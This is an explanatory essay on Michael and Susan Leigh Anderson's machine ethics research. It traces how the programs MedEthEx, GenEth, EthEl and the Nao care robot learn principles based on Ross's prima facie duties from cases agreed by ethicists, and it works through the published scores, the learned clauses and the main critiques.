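# "Robot Be Good": Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson on machine ethics learned from cases

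## What the 2010 article argued

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own behaviour ethically acceptable, whereas the more familiar ethics of technology concerns how people build, sell and use machines. One question in machine ethics is what a machine should do when two residents of a care home both want the television remote. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and his wife Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, helped found the field. They co-organised its first international symposium in 2005 and presented their case to the general public in the October 2010 issue of Scientific American.

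In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) argued that robots working among people should act on explicit ethical principles, and that machine learning can extract those principles from cases on which ethicists agree. In a small demonstration, Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot, used a learned principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to alert a supervisor. But most of the article is philosophical argument, because many people doubted that a program could contain any ethics.

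### Duties that can give way

The Andersons take their ethics from W. D. Ross, a Scottish philosopher who proposed in 1930 that people have several basic obligations at once. These are prima facie duties, from the Latin for "at first sight", and each one holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the situation. In the article's example, people should generally keep their promises, but someone who could prevent much harm by breaking a trivial promise ought to break it. The duty to keep promises still counts in that case, but the duty to prevent harm outweighs it. If the promise were more important or the harm smaller, the duty to keep the promise might be the stronger one.

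Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty should take priority when duties conflict. In UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, a university news story about the project, Susan Anderson blamed this gap for the theory's limited following. The Andersons set out to fill it by collecting cases in which the duties conflict but the right answer is clear, and having a program generalise from them. Their medication robot must balance three duties: to help the patient get the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm that missing a dose might cause, and to respect the autonomy of a competent adult, which it can violate by nagging or by reporting a refusal too soon.

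A robot could in theory respect all three without containing any ethical principles. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, James Moor (2007), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, calls such a machine an implicit ethical agent. Its designers build in the good behaviour, as they do with a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and calculates with them, and it can find a resolution that fits the facts when principles conflict. Moor thought explicit ethical robots were still futuristic in 2007, and he allowed that the difference between the two kinds may sometimes be a matter of degree. He reserved a further category, the full ethical agent, for beings with features such as consciousness and free will. The Andersons want explicit agents and have never tried to build full ones. Moor's scheme is still in use, and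 Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

### From unforeseen situations to agreed cases

The article opens with a scene in a care home. You ask the robot for the remote so that you can watch *The View*, but another resident wants to watch *The Price Is Right*. The robot gives her the remote and explains that you got to watch your show yesterday. No programmer could list every such situation in advance, and barring robots from any act that might raise an ethical concern would make them far less useful. The Andersons instead propose giving robots general principles that they can apply to cases nobody foresaw, such as who gets to read a new book first.

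A robot with a stated principle can also cite it when someone asks for a justification. An implicit agent might do the right thing just as often, but it would have no principle to cite. The Andersons think people will not feel comfortable around robots that cannot justify their actions in this way.

The Andersons argue against Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which many readers would have thought of as the principles to give a robot. Under these laws, from a 1942 short story, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing; it must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the other two. The Andersons cite Asimov's own *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), in which bullies order a robot to dismantle himself, and he can neither disobey nor defend himself without harming them. Moor raises a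 different problem, that the first law might oblige a household robot to leave home and prevent harm to strangers. The Andersons see the ranking of the laws as the deeper fault. In a later interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson explained that the duty at the top of a hierarchy becomes absolute, and for Ross no duty is absolute.

Some people hold that nobody can compute ethics in the first place. The Andersons answer with Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, for whom the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure to everyone affected. Bentham called this moral arithmetic, and computers do arithmetic well. With their colleague Chris Armen, the Andersons had already written a program, Jeremy, that carries it out. For each person whom an action affects, the program takes in the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure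 (on a scale from 2 to −2), its duration in days and its probability. It then computes

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

and picks the action with the highest total.

The same calculation also shows what most ethicists dislike about the theory. Suppose an action is certain to give four people mild pleasure (1) for three days and one person severe displeasure (−2) for five days. The total is 12 − 10 = 2, which is higher than the zero for doing nothing, so the program chooses the action whether or not the fifth person deserves to suffer. The Andersons accept this criticism, and they use Bentham's theory only to show that at least one plausible ethical theory is computable in principle. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute defending the theory goes further, citing the Andersons' program as evidence that a machine could do utilitarian sums more reliably than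 people can.

The Andersons address the objection that machines have no emotions and so cannot appreciate anyone's feelings. They reply that people often behave badly because of their emotions, or because they favour themselves and their families. A machine, they argue, could be impartial and still consider the feelings it detects in others.

Nobody has found a set of ethical principles that everyone accepts, but the Andersons' argument rests mainly on the claim that a robot does not need one. They say a robot works in a narrow domain, where most ethicists would agree about most particular situations. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think machines should not make autonomous decisions. This restriction is sensible, but it also concedes a good deal, since the article gives no test for how much agreement is enough. For years the Andersons included life-and-death decisions among those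 machines should not make. By 2021 Susan Anderson had come to think driverless cars were a different case, because they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers and because people would still have set the rules the cars follow.

### Other ways of learning from examples

The article names two rival proposals. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University suggested "democracy-dependent algorithms", which would search the web for what people have considered acceptable and use the statistics to answer new questions. They reasoned that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, so a machine that imitates millions may be safer than one that obeys a few experts. The obvious worry is that users will want a robot to behave better than the average person. In *What People Say?*, Rzepka and Araki (2017) were still pursuing web-based casuistry, or moral reasoning from past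 cases. In a chapter on medical machines, though, they also called for a top-down calculation of utility to accompany it.

In 2006, Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor proposed using neural networks to make ethical judgments. He trained a simple network on cases of killing and allowing to die that varied in motive and consequence, and it then classified new cases plausibly. But such a network gives no reasons for its answers, and Guarini himself concluded that it was not enough, because an agent needs principles to revise what it learned from its first cases. The Andersons want a robot that can justify its actions, so they reject a method that provides no reasons.

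### The quarrel over "needed exceptions"

The Andersons gave three grounds for preferring Ross's theory: it reflects the complexity of moral deliberation, combines concern for consequences with concern for rights and justice, and allows for needed exceptions. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that the appeal to exceptions begs the question. They argue that an ethical theory ought to settle whether the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified, so allowing those exceptions cannot count in its favour.

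Their own candidate is satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts happiness as the only good and settles for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They imagine a robot called HedonMed that calculates how its actions would affect everyone's happiness and uses rules of thumb only when it lacks time or information. It treats a patient's autonomy as one part of her welfare, and will violate it on the rare occasions when her welfare requires that.

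The charge of question-begging is a good one, and it applies to the whole method as well as to Ross, since a program that generalises from ethicists' verdicts will inherit their mistakes. HedonMed is less convincing as a remedy. Lucas and Comstock write as if the Andersons' robot stopped calculating whenever it reached a prima facie duty, but a prima facie duty does not end the calculation. They also assume that the robot would never override a fully autonomous patient. The principle printed in 2010 has the robot challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare, and the article assumes that she is a competent adult. HedonMed also starts from expert judgements, and it would suppress any verdict so inhumane that its users would switch it off. The two approaches give the same answer in the medication case,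 and Lucas and Comstock accept that robots should begin with something like Ross's duties, because the technology for HedonMed does not exist.

### Whether anyone should build such machines

Two ethicists at Delft, van Wynsberghe and Robbins, made a more sweeping attack in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They examined the reasons machine ethicists give for their work, rejected all of them, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. Several of those reasons appear in the 2010 article. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if designers cannot predict what a complex machine will do, they can restrict where it operates. Nobody needs to foresee the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, because it only plays Go. If a machine might hurt someone, the usual answer is a safety feature, like the guard on a lawnmower.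 They also think it is inconsistent to advertise a machine as unpredictable and ask the public to trust it. In their view, the claim that robots could behave better than people presupposes a standard of moral truth that philosophers have not agreed on, and handing decisions to robots could erode people's own moral skill.

The reply, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), has eight authors, including both Andersons. Each author or pair answers separately, and they do not all agree. The Andersons deny that ethics reduces to preventing harm. A robot minding a small child might rightly push him over, and hurt him a little, to keep him from running in front of a car. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher in Pisa, gives a case that is harder to answer. A gravely weakened patient of sound mind decides to stop eating, and her care robot goes on feeding her,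 so something is wrong even though the robot feeds her safely.

The Andersons answer the concern about trust by saying that a single learned principle drives all of their robot's behaviour, so anyone can inspect the principle and the agreed cases behind it. This deals with the alleged inconsistency fairly well, because people can know the principle in advance even when they cannot foresee the situation. It does not show that the public would trust such a robot. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol and another of the eight, notes that nobody has run the field trials that could settle this. He also sides with the critics in writing that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable and carry a danger of their own. In his laboratory, changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one. But he considers the call to halt commercial development premature, since only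 a handful of laboratory prototypes existed.

The critics' proposal to restrict the context is closer to the Andersons' position than either side acknowledges. The Andersons also want to keep domains narrow and leave contested decisions to people. The two sides disagree about whether an ordinary care home, where residents ask for the remote and refuse pills, is narrow enough for built-in safety to cover everything that matters, and the Andersons have the stronger argument.

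### The first ethical robot in the press

In the article's text, Anderson and Anderson wrote that "to our knowledge" Nao was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. A caption and a timeline on the same pages omit that caveat, and UConn Today announced that what the pair had done had "never been done before". A notice on the Moral Machines blog, *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), more precisely described Nao as the first robotic implementation of EthEl, the Andersons' earlier medication-reminding program. The Andersons' claim has held up reasonably well. Six years later, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reported no known ethical robots besides the Andersons' and its own.

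The learning took place while the Andersons were designing the software for their 2010 robot, Nao. They then wrote the finished principle into Nao's program, where anyone could read it. Nature ran a feature on ethical robots on 1 July 2015, according to *Ethical Robotics discussed in a Nature News Article* (2015), a notice from Verifiable Autonomy, a British research project that contributed to the feature. The feature presented Nao as a frequently cited experiment and as an example of machine learning, in contrast to robots whose designers write the rules. It made two points that don't fit the 2010 robot. It suggested that such a robot could improve as it met more situations, and reported a fear that the principles it arrived at would be opaque because they are not written into the code.

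## How an ethical principle is learned from cases

The Andersons worked out their learning method four years before the Nao demonstration, in a program called MedEthEx. It advises a health worker when a competent adult patient has refused the treatment she recommended. The health worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The program identifies which option is ethically preferable, and she decides whether to follow the advice. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) presented the program as a first step towards machines that would deal with patients directly.

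The duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which sets out four: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare) and justice. MedEthEx uses all but justice. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, gave several reasons for starting with medicine, including that biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do.

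Each action gets a score on each duty. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably let the patient suffer severe, preventable harm, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. The beneficence score has the same range and measures gains and losses in quality of life. Autonomy has only three values here. Trying again scores −1, accepting a decision of doubtful autonomy scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous decision scores +2. A fully autonomous decision must rest on sufficient understanding and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, medication or irrational fear.

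### Four patients

The first patient has an infection that is likely to kill him. He refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. His decision is fully autonomous, so the health worker should accept it. The second patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. He is misinformed, but too little is at stake to justify pressing him.

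The third patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself that he no longer has cancer, so the doctor should try again. The fourth refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large benign growth from his face that has damaged his career and social life. The doctor believes he is refusing because of depression, and she should try again because the operation could transform his life.

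The program works with duty differentials, which are the preferred action's scores minus the other action's scores. The table lists scores and differentials in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Preferred | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| 2. Virus | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
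| 3. Chemotherapy | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| 4. Facial growth | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

The verdicts come from a discussion of similar cases by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist.

### Tightening the bounds

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming (ILP), which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The four cases are the positive examples. Swapping the two actions in each case gives four negative examples, because if accepting is better than trying again for the first patient, then trying again is not better than accepting. The swap reverses every sign, so (−4, −4, 3) becomes (4, 4, −3).

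Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe the search in *GenEth*, a paper on their later program. It begins with a single clause whose minimum differentials are as low as possible, so the clause covers every example, including the negative ones. The algorithm then raises the minimums until the clause covers no negative examples. If this also excludes some positive examples, the algorithm starts another clause for them and repeats the process.

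In the published numbers, the negative examples have autonomy differentials of −3, −2, 2 and 2. The clause for the first patient can therefore exclude them all by requiring at least 3 on autonomy, with no limit on harm or benefit. But that minimum also excludes the other three patients, so the algorithm adds clauses for them. It ends with four clauses, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them.

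| Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | In words | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | any | at least 3 | Accept a fully autonomous refusal, whatever it costs the patient | 9 |
| at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | Accept a doubtful refusal if it risks no harm and no great loss of benefit | 2 |
| at least 1 | any | at least −2 | Try again if the refusal is doubtful and would lead to any harm | 6 |
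| any | at least 3 | at least −2 | Try again if the refusal is doubtful and would lose the patient a great benefit | 1 |

The last column divides up all the cases the dilemma allows, counting each once even where two clauses cover it. Under the combined clauses, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forfeit a great benefit. Any harm is enough, while a loss of benefit has to be severe, which fits Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson say that this principle was implicit in what ethicists already thought but that, as far as they know, nobody had stated it before.

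### Why the program does not use weights

A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each differential by its weight and choose the action with the higher total. Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights cannot express how these duties relate. The derivation below, from the published differentials, confirms this for these four cases.

Let n, b and a be the weights on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The weighted total must be positive in every case.

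- Case 1 requires 3a > 4n + 4b.
- Case 3 requires 2n + 2b > 2a, and so 4n + 4b > 4a. Together with case 1 this gives 3a > 4a, so a must be below 0.
- Case 2 requires 2a > 2b.
- Case 4 requires 4b > 2a, and so 2b > a. Together with case 2 this gives 2a > a, so a must be above 0.

No number meets both conditions, so no set of weights fits the cases. Autonomy has to outweigh severe harm and a great loss of benefit combined in the first case, but be outweighed by much smaller stakes in the third, even though its differential only falls from 3 to 2.

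The result depends on the scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored +7 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in every possible case of the dilemma. The Andersons' argument therefore rules out weights only on their five-point scale, and a designer who could change the scores could still use them. The clauses are still the better choice because full autonomy acts as a veto in this dilemma, and a veto is easier to see in a rule than in an inflated score.

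### What the 14 unseen cases show

The dilemma allows 18 cases, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. After training on four of them, the program gave the right answer in the other 14. This is a modest result because there are so few possible cases, and the first clause of the principle alone settles the nine that involve a fully autonomous refusal.

On the published numbers, 12 of the 14 unseen cases also follow from the training cases without any real generalisation. They need only what Anderson and colleagues call a commonsense inference, that if an action is right in one case, it should be right in any other case where every duty favours it at least as much. The other two cases involve a doubtful refusal that risks some harm or severe harm but no loss of benefit. The program got these right because its algorithm is biased towards limiting as few duties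 as possible, so the third clause sets no limit on beneficence.

The same preference leads to a contradiction in cases slightly different from the 18, all of which assume that the treatment does the patient no harm. Suppose the cancer patient's chemotherapy would prolong his life a little but make it much worse. Trying again would score +1 on nonmaleficence and −2 on beneficence, and accepting would score −1 and +2. The differentials for trying again are (2, −4, −2), which meet the third clause. Those for accepting are (−2, 4, 2), which meet the fourth. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. The Andersons could fix this by asking ethicists about such a patient and training on the answer, a revision their method allows. But the pain of treatment is an ordinary reason for refusing chemotherapy, and the principle's perfect score on the 18 cases did not reveal the problem.

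The program also depends on people for the scores. Someone has to decide that the man with the facial growth is depressed and that the man with religious objections is not merely afraid. MedEthEx asks the health worker questions and converts the answers into numbers, but much of the moral difficulty is in answering the questions.

### Learning the duties as well

MedEthEx started with its duties and scales already in place, whereas the later program, GenEth, builds them from scratch in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a case, names the features that matter ethically and says which action is better. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action, or to minimise it if it is present in the worse one. Anderson and Anderson (2015) say in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that they leave the features and duties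 open to minimise bias.

Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, a driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave her in control. In the second, a driver weaves in and out of his lane on an empty road, and the car should take over. The third driver is speeding to a hospital, which adds two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. In the fourth case, a hay bale is ahead and another vehicle is close behind, and the ethicist needs a wider scale to describe the danger. After six cases, GenEth had a principle with five clauses.

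Much of this growth comes from contradictions. Suppose two cases have identical scores but the ethicist gives opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the scores leave out. Either one case has a feature that nobody has mentioned, or the scale is too coarse to show that a feature is stronger in one than in the other. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to find the difference.

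This is the most attractive part of the method, because it makes people say what they had left unsaid. But one of the verdicts may be wrong, and an ethicist determined to keep both can nearly always find some difference between the two situations. The procedure includes no test for whether a new feature is ethically relevant or just an excuse to keep both verdicts.

GenEth also bears on an old dispute about how to classify the Andersons' work. In their book *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treated it as "top-down", meaning that it starts from an ethical theory and implements it. The Andersons objected on the book's blog in *For the record* (2008), writing that their current approach was far from top-down, since it assumed no particular features or duties. They also complained that the book faulted Beauchamp and Childress's principles for giving conflicting advice,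 which is to be expected of prima facie duties. Wallach replied that he had never seen anything written about the new approach and had heard of it only briefly over lunch.

Both sides were partly right. MedEthEx was top-down in that it took its duties from a textbook, but it learned how to balance them from cases, which is bottom-up. The Andersons were describing the approach that became GenEth, which is much less top-down. But even GenEth relies on a good deal of theory, since it assumes that ethics consists of duties that come in degrees.

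### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test to evaluate GenEth's principles, based on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving, then compared their answers with the program's. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and on every question most of the ethicists chose the same answer as the program.

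One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four disagreed 3, 3, 4 and 7 times, so without her the agreement rate is 95 of 112, or 85%. The Andersons had also trained the program on the cases behind 60% of the questions. On those questions it could only repeat the verdicts it had learned. Agreement on them shows that other ethicists share those verdicts, which matters because the method depends on consensus, but it is no evidence that the principles generalise.

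Questions about treatment refusal, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses, were the most contested. The Andersons remark that people are less likely to want a machine in such a sensitive area anyway. But they had chosen medicine in 2006 because ethicists agreed about it, and they had described the project ethicist's views as reflecting a general consensus. The test suggests that this consensus was weaker than they had assumed, although the majority still sided with the program.

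Even perfect agreement would show only that a principle matches what ethicists think, not that the ethicists are right. The test also doesn't measure how well a machine would do if it had to work out the scores itself.

### Objections to intuition, and to the treatment of autonomy

Hooker and Kim, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, think the reliance on ethicists' verdicts is a mistake. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, they point out that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found people's moral intuitions shifting with irrelevant details of the situation. They add that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. The evidence for this last claim is thin because, as they concede in a footnote, the review they cite examined whether ethicists live up to their beliefs and did not directly study their intuitions. Michael Anderson, by contrast,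 says in Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview that people who have spent their careers on ethics probably see further than people who rely on everyday intuition, which he calls partial and inconsistent.

Hooker and Kim also object that the method is no use where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such areas, but a machine may end up in one anyway, and it would then be making a choice even if it did nothing.

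To support their complaint about autonomy, they describe a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise the share price for 10,000 stockholders. They argue that to forbid this, the Andersons would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, yet with a single stockholder −2 would be enough. The value of her autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people stand to gain. This would be a serious objection to a weighted sum, but the Andersons rejected weighted sums. MedEthEx's first clause puts no limit on how much benefit autonomy can override, and a program trained on the manager's case could learn a similar clause.

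Hooker and Kim's second complaint is more damaging. The Andersons say a machine violates a patient's autonomy when it tells a supervisor that she has refused her medicine. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only the authors' expert opinion. On Hooker and Kim's account, an action violates someone's autonomy when it interferes with her plans of action. A patient who would merely prefer the supervisor not to know has no plan for the report to interfere with. If the report would take away a privilege she plans to use, the machine may report her refusal only if she gave informed consent to that arrangement beforehand.

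Asking for consent in advance is a good idea, and the Andersons could adopt it. But the underlying definition of violating autonomy seems too narrow, because it implies that a robot could tell a patient's neighbours about her illness without violating her autonomy, as long as it upset none of her plans. Hooker and Kim also don't analyse what counts as interference, because they think it is clear enough in practice, so applying their definition still requires some judgement about cases.

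The Andersons' best reply is one they have made since 2006, when they based their method on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Rawls proposed moving back and forth between particular judgements and general principles, revising each in light of the other until they are consistent. On this view, an intuition is a starting point, and we may have to reject a verdict that conflicts with an otherwise convincing principle. A program can help by applying the principle strictly and exposing conflicts that people would overlook.

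In practice the Andersons' programs do only half of this. ILP has to cover every positive example and no negative one, so it always changes the principle to fit the verdicts. Only the ethicists can withdraw a verdict, and if they all share a prejudice, the cases will be consistent and nothing will prompt them to do so. Philosophers call this narrow reflective equilibrium. The wide form also tests judgements against rival theories and the arguments for them. Hooker and Kim's consent rule could be one such test. If it disagreed with the learned principle about a patient, the ethicists would have a reason to reconsider their verdict.

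## How the robot chooses its actions

The harm from a missed dose usually grows by the hour, so Nao needed a way to apply its principle again and again as the morning went on. Before it starts, an overseer, typically a physician, enters five facts about the medicine:

- the time to take it
- the greatest harm that missing it could cause
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the greatest good it could do
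- how long it would take for that good to be lost

Anderson and Anderson write that the robot uses these to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates its three duties, and that it updates the levels as time passes. Reminding gradually scores higher on preventing harm and doing good, while not reminding scores lower. Nao waits until reminding ranks above not reminding under its principle, then walks to the patient, brings the medicine and speaks to her. If she refuses, the robot similarly compares notifying the overseer with leaving the matter alone. It e-mails the overseer only when she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The timing of reminders depends on the medicine, so nobody programs a fixed schedule.

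### One missed dose

Nao's procedure comes from an earlier program, EthEl. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock describe how EthEl's scores would change for a patient they call Edith. The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. Lucas and Comstock give only the starting score for not reminding. The later ones follow from EthEl's rule that not reminding loses what reminding gains, assuming the autonomy score for not reminding stays the same.

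| Time | Remind | Don't remind | Differentials for reminding |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour late, no danger yet | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +2 | 0, 0, −3 |
| Considerable threat to her well-being | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +2 | 2, 2, −3 |
| Highest possible stakes | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | 4, 4, −3 |

Lucas and Comstock add up each action's scores, which puts reminding ahead from the second row onwards. The Andersons' programs instead check differentials against clauses. Under MedEthEx's four clauses, the robot would never remind Edith, however ill she became. This is because not reminding leads by 3 on autonomy in every row, which satisfies the first clause, protecting fully autonomous refusals, while reminding never satisfies any clause.

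The problem is the +2, which in MedEthEx marks a fully autonomous decision. If not reminding scored +1, as it would if the decision's autonomy were in doubt, the third clause would favour a reminder as soon as reminding scored one point better on harm. So EthEl needs either a lower autonomy score or a different principle, and the principle printed in 2010 is worded differently.

### The missing condition

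The Andersons applied the treatment-refusal principle to medication by analogy. The same three duties conflict in both dilemmas, and notifying the overseer replaces trying again to change the patient's mind. But the 2006 principle permits a challenge only if the refusal is not fully autonomous. The 2010 wording drops that condition, so a failure to prevent harm, or a severe violation of the duty to promote the patient's welfare, is enough to justify a challenge. Deriving this rule from MedEthEx's clauses would require deleting the first clause and removing the limits on autonomy from the third and fourth.

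The two versions often agree. Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who declines a medicine that would only make her more comfortable. They score notifying at (0, 1, −2) and not notifying at (0, −1, 2). Under both versions the robot should not notify, because she risks no harm and would lose only a small benefit.

MedEthEx and Nao's printed principle disagree about a patient who knows exactly what she is refusing and would suffer for it. When a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, MedEthEx would have his health worker accept the decision, whereas Nao's principle would have the robot e-mail his doctor. The 2010 article assumes that the patient is a competent adult, but this does not replace the missing condition about full autonomy. MedEthEx's patients were also competent adults, and some of their refusals were still not fully autonomous.

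The change is defensible. MedEthEx relied on a health worker to judge whether a refusal was autonomous, and Nao has no one beside it to do that. It makes sense for the robot to alert someone who can find out, and an e-mail doesn't force the patient to take her medicine. But the analogy is loose, because a doctor who tries again is continuing a conversation with her own patient, while a robot that notifies her is reporting what the patient did in private. The analogy is weaker still for a first reminder, since a patient who has forgotten her medicine hasn't refused anything.

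### Choosing among six actions

Nao compared only two actions at a time. The 2010 article also described a hypothetical, more capable EthEl that would charge its batteries, make rounds offering drinks, fetch a nurse for a resident in distress, and give out medicine at ten o'clock. Such a robot has to rank all the actions available to it at any moment. The Andersons built one with the roboticist Vincent Berenz and called it a value-driven agent. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives its scores and principle in full.

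The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions:

- low battery
- fully charged
- time for a medication reminder
- already reminded
- medicine refused
- no interaction
- persistent immobility
- already engaged
- already warned
- warning ignored

A decision tree, a branching series of tests, uses the answers to score each of six actions on seven duties. The robot can charge, remind the patient, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn her that it will notify the overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. A principle with ten clauses then ranks the actions, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one.

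In the published example, a reminder is due, the robot has already given it, the patient has refused the medicine, and the battery is full. The table lists the actions in their final order. It leaves out two duties, avoiding non-interaction and preventing persistent immobility, because every action scores 0 on both.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
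|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

When the robot compares warning with notifying, the differentials for warning are +1 on autonomy and 0 on every other duty. Warning therefore satisfies the fifth clause, which requires at least −1 on readiness and at least 0 on every other duty. Notifying does not, because its differential on autonomy is −1. Liao and colleagues cite only this clause, but warning also satisfies the third, which gives a more informative reason because it requires a differential of at least +1 on autonomy.

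Compared with seeking a task, warning leads by 1 on readiness and 2 on harm, and trails by 2 on good and 1 on autonomy. The seventh clause requires a lead of at least 1 on harm. It allows a deficit of up to 1 on commitments and 2 on good, but none on preventing immobility, and it sets no limit for the other duties. Warning meets these conditions, though its deficit on good is the largest the clause allows.

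Autonomy is one of the duties that the seventh clause does not limit, so one degree of harm prevention can outweigh any violation of autonomy if the action stays within the clause's other limits. MedEthEx protected a fully autonomous refusal, but none of the ten clauses does. The robot could not have applied that protection anyway, because it perceives that the patient refused but not why. The earlier robot, Nao, had information about how much the medicine matters, but none of the ten perceptions records this, so on this description a missed vitamin and a missed dose of insulin produce the same scores.

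The clauses can also conflict. Liao and colleagues publish a variant in which the battery is low and charging scores +2 on readiness. Charging then leads seeking a task by 3 on readiness and trails by 2 on good, which exactly satisfies the ninth clause. But seeking a task satisfies the fourth clause against charging, so each action beats the other. Liao and colleagues do not mention this conflict, though their definitions would treat it as a tie. It doesn't affect the robot's choice in their example because warning still ranks first. If the same scores came up when no warning was needed, the robot would have no reason to choose charging over seeking a task.

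### How much the scores decide

The project ethicist supplied the examples from which the decision tree learned its scores, and she also developed the seven duties using GenEth. Much of the ethical judgement is therefore made before the robot applies the principle. For example, the robot warns a patient before reporting her because the scores treat a warning as just as good at preventing harm as a notification, and less intrusive. None of the ten clauses requires it to warn her first.

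The ethicist's score of +1 for warning on harm is open to dispute, because a warning prevents harm only if the patient gives in, while a notification brings in a doctor. If the ethicist had scored the warning at 0, notifying would lead by one point on harm. That would satisfy the seventh clause, while warning would satisfy no clause when compared with notifying, so the robot would report the patient without warning her. Since changing one score by a point reverses the decision, anyone who wants to check the robot's ethics needs to inspect the examples behind the tree as carefully as the principle.

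### Explaining a choice

The Andersons argued in 2010 that a robot with an explicit principle could justify what it did. But Liao and colleagues write that the value-driven agent could not yet explain its actions, because much of its knowledge was only implicit. They make explanations possible by using assumption-based argumentation, a kind of logic in which a conclusion stands unless a counterargument defeats one of its assumptions.

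Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour, which assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable. In the example, reminding and engaging satisfy no duty, so they get no argument. If a clause ranks one of the remaining actions above another, the higher one generates an argument against the lower. No argument attacks warning, and the arguments based on it defeat notifying, seeking a task and charging. Liao and colleagues prove that the method always agrees with the sorting, in the sense that if only one action can come first, it is the only one whose argument must be accepted.

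The robot can then explain its choice. It warned the patient instead of charging because preventing some harm mattered more than staying ready, even though the warning intruded somewhat on her autonomy. The two actions score the same on doing good, so the explanation leaves that duty out. The same logic can resolve contradictory sensor readings. If the battery reads as both low and fully charged, and the robot also perceives that the battery is abnormal, it rejects the "fully charged" reading and keeps the "low" one.

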